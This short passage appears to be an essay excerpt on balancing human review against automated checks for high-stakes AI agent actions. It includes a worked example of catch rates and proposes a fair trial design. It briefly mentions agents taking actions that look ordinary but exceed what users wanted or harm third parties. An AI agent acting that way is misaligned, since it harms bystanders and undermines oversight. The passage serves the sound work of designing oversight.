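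Supporters of automated checks have to show that their systems can recognise high-stakes decisions before it is too late to involve a person. Suppose people stop 90% of the harmful high-stakes actions they see, and the automated check stops 50%. If the software sends 80% of these decisions to people and leaves the rest to the check, together they stop 82% of the harmful actions. If it sends only 20% to people, they stop 58%. Supporters also need to test the checks on actions that look ordinary but exceed what the user wanted, and on actions that harm people who never gave the agent an instruction. If people handle only the rare, difficult cases, someone also has to show that these reviewers keep the skills to judge them.

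A fair trial would give both arrangements the same tasks and stated goals, and would weigh the results against the time people spent. It would also ask everyone affected by the work about the result, including people who had never used the agent.
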